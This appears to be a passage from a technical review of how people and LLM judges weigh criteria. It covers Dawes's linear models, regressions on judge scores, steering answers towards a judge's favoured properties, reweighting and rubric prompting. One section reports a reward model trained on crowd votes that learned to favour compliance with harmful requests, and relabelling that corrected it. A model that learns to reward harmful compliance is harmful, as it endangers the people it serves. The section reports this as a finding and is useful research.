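Dawes summarised five comparisons in which people predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several measurements. In each, researchers fitted a weighted sum to a judge's predictions and used it in place of the judge. The fitted models were more accurate than the judges on average, and some researchers believed the weights had captured the judges' expertise while removing their inconsistency. To test this, Dawes and Corrigan replaced the fitted weights with random ones of the same signs. The table gives the average correlation between each set of predictions and the outcome.

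| Outcome | Judges | Models fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

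Random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, so the fitted models' success was not evidence that their particular weights were right. The same arithmetic applies to predicting a rater's verdicts, although that is a different task from predicting an outcome.

The ellipses also show that a weighted sum can predict well when the true rule is not one. The experimenters had calculated each value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were the ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term in that rule is an interaction, yet adding the three measurements gave a correlation of 0.97.

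### Do more flexible models predict better?

If raters combine criteria in a more complicated way, a more flexible model might predict their choices better. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had ten LLM judges each score 2,000 answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. They then compared several ways of predicting an overall rating from the ten scores.

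| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten scores | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The additive model fits a separate curve for each score, so an improvement from poor to fair can count for more than one from good to excellent. It doesn't allow interactions, whereas the neural network does. The network's advantage of 0.003 is negligible on a test set of 400 answers. The additive model's gain over linear regression is larger but harder to interpret. The paper describes the linear baseline as a regression applied to the average score, so the baseline may not have had a separate weight for each judge. In that case, the gain could come from weighting the judges separately and not from the curves.

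A language model, not people, rated these answers in the roles of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one persona chosen at random for each answer. When the researchers used the average rating of all 14 personas instead, R² rose to 0.695 for the additive model and 0.690 for the network. Removing disagreement between personas therefore raised R² far more than allowing interactions did.

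*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) also found almost no benefit from more flexible models. In three comparisons, it started with a weighted sum of criterion scores and added one kind of complexity at a time. Curves for individual criteria changed predictive performance by between −0.004 and +0.002, and interactions between two criteria added at most 0.002. More complex interactions added at most 0.002 and in one case reduced performance by 0.012.

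*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgements on each criterion fixed, and changed only how they were combined into a total. Neither a more elaborate weighting scheme nor grouping the criteria into a hierarchy gave a consistent improvement. These results fit the comparison by Movva and colleagues, in which a language model that read the answers themselves predicted choices much better than a regression on 32 features. Predictions seem to lose more accuracy because the scores leave out some qualities of the answers than because of how the scores are combined.

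Conference reviews are a counterexample. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studied 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where reviewers score each paper on several criteria and give it an overall rating. Its model can fit any function in which a higher criterion score never lowers the overall rating, with a penalty that pulls the function towards a weighted sum. Cross-validation selected a penalty of zero, and an exact weighted sum had the largest held-out error of all the penalty settings. The effect of raising one criterion score on the overall rating depended substantially on the other scores.

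The result may differ because the reviewers scored the criteria themselves. When a separate scorer makes mistakes, interactions become even harder to detect than the main weights, because an interaction depends on two scores being right. The large number of reviews also makes small departures from a weighted sum detectable.

### Steering answers towards a judge's preferences

A stronger test changes the answers and checks whether the scores move as the weights predict. Li and colleagues did this in 2024 with models that are now old. In each type of question, they took the three properties that their regression ranked highest for a judge and the three it ranked lowest. They then instructed four chat models to write answers with one set or the other, and compared the scores of these answers with those of the models' ordinary answers.

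A model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, is how often a judge prefers its answer to a reference answer by GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, when the researchers steered answers towards the judge's top three properties, followed by the change when they steered towards the bottom three.

| Model writing the answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
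|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | +12.9 / −3.2 | −0.6 / −5.1 | +3.8 / −2.5 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | +14.5 / −2.0 | +0.7 / −0.4 | 0.0 / −5.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +28.8 / −0.7 | +2.8 / −3.1 | +1.3 / −20.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | +31.9 / +2.0 | +0.8 / −27.9 | 0.0 / −15.0 |

The two LLM judges reacted in opposite ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave large rewards for its favourite properties and very small penalties for its least favourite ones, whereas GPT-4-Turbo gave an average reward of only 0.9 points and an average penalty of 9.1. Most of that penalty comes from a 27.9-point drop for GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. They started at 50%, so they could drop further than the other models' answers, which started at 9% to 14%. But their drop was also the largest in log-odds, at 1.26, compared with at most 0.52 for any other model's answers.

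GPT-4-Turbo's top property was usually the absence of severe errors. This may explain the small rewards, because a model can't remove errors it doesn't detect, however clear the instruction, though it can easily adopt a style the judge disfavours.

The human judges were two of the paper's authors, who compared answers to 80 questions. Changes of a few points in that column could easily be due to chance, though drops of 15 and 20 points are less likely to be. The weights for human preferences came from Chatbot Arena users, so the test relied on the two authors sharing those users' tastes.

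Results were more consistent on MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10. Steering towards the top properties raised the average grade by 0.08 to 0.37, and steering towards the bottom ones lowered it by 0.04 to 0.59. All 16 changes were in the expected direction, compared with 14 of 16 on AlpacaEval with LLM judges. The weights came from pairwise choices and simpler judge instructions, so these results are good evidence that the weights' general direction carries over to other forms of grading.

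The experiment does not confirm the weight of any single property, because each set of instructions changed three properties at once and probably affected others, such as length. It also had no comparison with three properties from the middle of the list, so it is hard to know how much of each gain came from asking for the properties the judge favours most and how much would have come from asking for almost any desirable properties.

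Li and colleagues also tested the regressions as a whole. They used each judge's regression to label about 4,000 pairs, leaving out pairs with a predicted probability between 35% and 65%. They then trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, to favour the predicted winners, and trained other copies to favour the predicted losers. All 16 changes in score were in the expected direction. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, Alpaca-7B's win rate was 6.5% before this training, 17.3% after training on the predicted winners and 4.1% after training on the predicted losers. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the three rates were 3.1%, 4.1% and 2.0%. The Alpaca models were weak, so training on almost any sensible labels might have improved them.

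### Refitting a judge's weights to outside labels

Cao and colleagues used weights to change a judge's verdicts. They kept each judge's 87 criterion scores but fitted new weights to a dataset's reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. The reweighted judge picked whichever answer had the higher weighted sum. On a held-out quarter of the pairs, agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% for the judges' own verdicts to 71.97% after reweighting, averaged over 21 judges and 17 datasets. Every judge's average agreement rose.

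One dataset, RM-Bench, accounts for 1.7 of the 5.5 points. The researchers used only its pairs of a plain good answer and an elaborate bad one. The longer answer almost never wins in these pairs, so weights that favour plain text do very well on them. Agreement rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

On JudgeBench, average agreement fell by 2.35 points. It dropped from 93.5% to 80.5% for Kimi-K3, a strong judge, but rose from 50.6% to 66.9% for the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. A weighted sum can improve on a poor judge's verdicts, but a strong judge's verdict on a hard problem may depend on reasoning that 87 separate comparisons don't capture. JudgeBench also had only 463 training pairs for estimating 87 weights.

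The new weights describe how the judge's scores relate to the reference labels, and may not match the judge's own priorities. The labels also differ between datasets. Always choosing the wordier answer would match 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, so a single weight on verbosity could not suit both. Neither figure measures how much weight a judge gives verbosity.

Part of the gain may also come from better measurement. Each overall verdict came from a single request, while the criterion scores for a pair came from 174 requests. Combining so many readings should remove some noise whatever the weights are, as the fitted models in Dawes's review improved on inconsistent judges. To separate the two effects, researchers could apply weights fitted to the judge's own verdicts, or equal weights with sensible signs, to the same scores. Only the improvement beyond those baselines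 would come from better weights.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Another way to adapt a judge is to fine-tune it, which means training the model itself on labelled pairs. Cao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reweighting on four judges, first with 256 labels from each dataset and then with all 35,156 training labels.

| Judge | Unadapted | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
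|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting was better than fine-tuning for every judge, but with all the labels, fine-tuning was better for three of the four. Unlike a fixed set of weights, a fine-tuned model can learn to detect different features or to weigh criteria differently from one question to the next. It can also still give its verdict in one request instead of 174.

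Reweighting sometimes improved predictions with as few as 32 labels per dataset. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, rose from 63.8% to 66.0%. Many different sets of 87 weights would fit 32 labels perfectly, so the fitted weights must depend heavily on a penalty or a similar constraint.

### Comparison with rubric prompting

Developers more often adapt a judge by describing the important criteria in its prompt. Cao and colleagues took the six criteria with the largest weights for each judge and dataset and put them in the prompt as a rubric. They compared this method with a weighted sum of the scores on the same six criteria.

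They also measured how close each method's weights were to the target weights, the full set of 87 fitted to the reference labels. For the unadapted judge and the judge with a rubric, they first inferred weights from each judge's verdicts. The table gives accuracy, with the cosine similarity to the target weights in brackets.

| Judge | Unadapted | Rubric in the prompt | Six refitted weights | All 87 refitted weights |
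|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% (0.59) | 66.8% (0.54) | 68.6% (0.57) | 69.5% (1.00) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% (0.60) | 68.1% (0.74) | 70.9% (0.59) | 71.6% (1.00) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% (0.51) | 73.3% (0.72) | 73.3% (0.57) | 74.3% (1.00) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% (0.70) | 68.1% (0.72) | 70.7% (0.60) | 72.0% (1.00) |

The rubric made all four judges more accurate, but it moved Qwen3.5-4B's weights further from the target. With the rubric, Qwen3.5-9B's weights were much closer to the target than the six refitted weights were, but its accuracy was 2.8 points lower than theirs. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a judge weights the criteria as intended.

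The last two columns are a real example of what Dawes described. Replacing 87 weights with six reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, even though the similarity between the two sets of weights is at most 0.60. Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one description of what matters over the other.

The rubric may also have changed how the judges assessed the answers. After the researchers added it, each judge's original criterion scores predicted its verdicts less well, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. That could happen if the judges assessed the answers differently on individual criteria, or combined the criteria in a way that a weighted sum can't express. Collecting the criterion scores again with the rubric in place would help distinguish these explanations.

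### Relabelling harmful choices

Researchers can also intervene on the training data. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users strongly disliked refusals and often voted for an answer that complied with a harmful request. The researchers reversed the human verdict in up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature. They then trained a reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the corrected data and compared it with one trained on the original votes.

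The test was the safety portion of RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. After the researchers reversed 1,000 verdicts, the score rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% interval.

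This is good evidence that the feature identifies the votes responsible for much of the unsafe behaviour, but it does not establish that users rejected those answers because they were refusals. Movva and colleagues note that their features may not cause people's choices, and that a model can learn from a feature whether or not it does. If users had objected to something else that refusals share, such as a lecturing tone, the reward model could still have learned to avoid refusals.

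The same correction changed the ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on LMArena's Elo scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such a gain would raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%. Of the 30 ranked models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points.

### Weights for individual people

Fitting weights for each person tests whether accounting for differences between people improves predictions. Movva and colleagues used the Community Alignment data, which identify the annotator behind each choice, to estimate how much each feature's weight varied between annotators. The weight for writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Annotators disliked paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred them, which a pooled weight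 would hide.

To test whether personal weights help, the researchers fitted a general model to the half of the annotators who had made the fewest choices. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. They started from the general weight and moved away from it only as far as the data justified. They then tested the result on the rest of that person's conversations.

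With 16 conversations, the personal weight improved the AUC by up to 1.1% over the general model. With only a few conversations, choosing those in which the answers differed most in format gave larger gains than choosing at random. The improvement is small partly because the researchers changed just one weight. Many pairs of answers also hardly differ in format, so a person may feel strongly about lists even if knowing this rarely changes the prediction. The researchers limited the adjustment to format because a model that also adapted to each person's political preferences could tell people only what they already believe.
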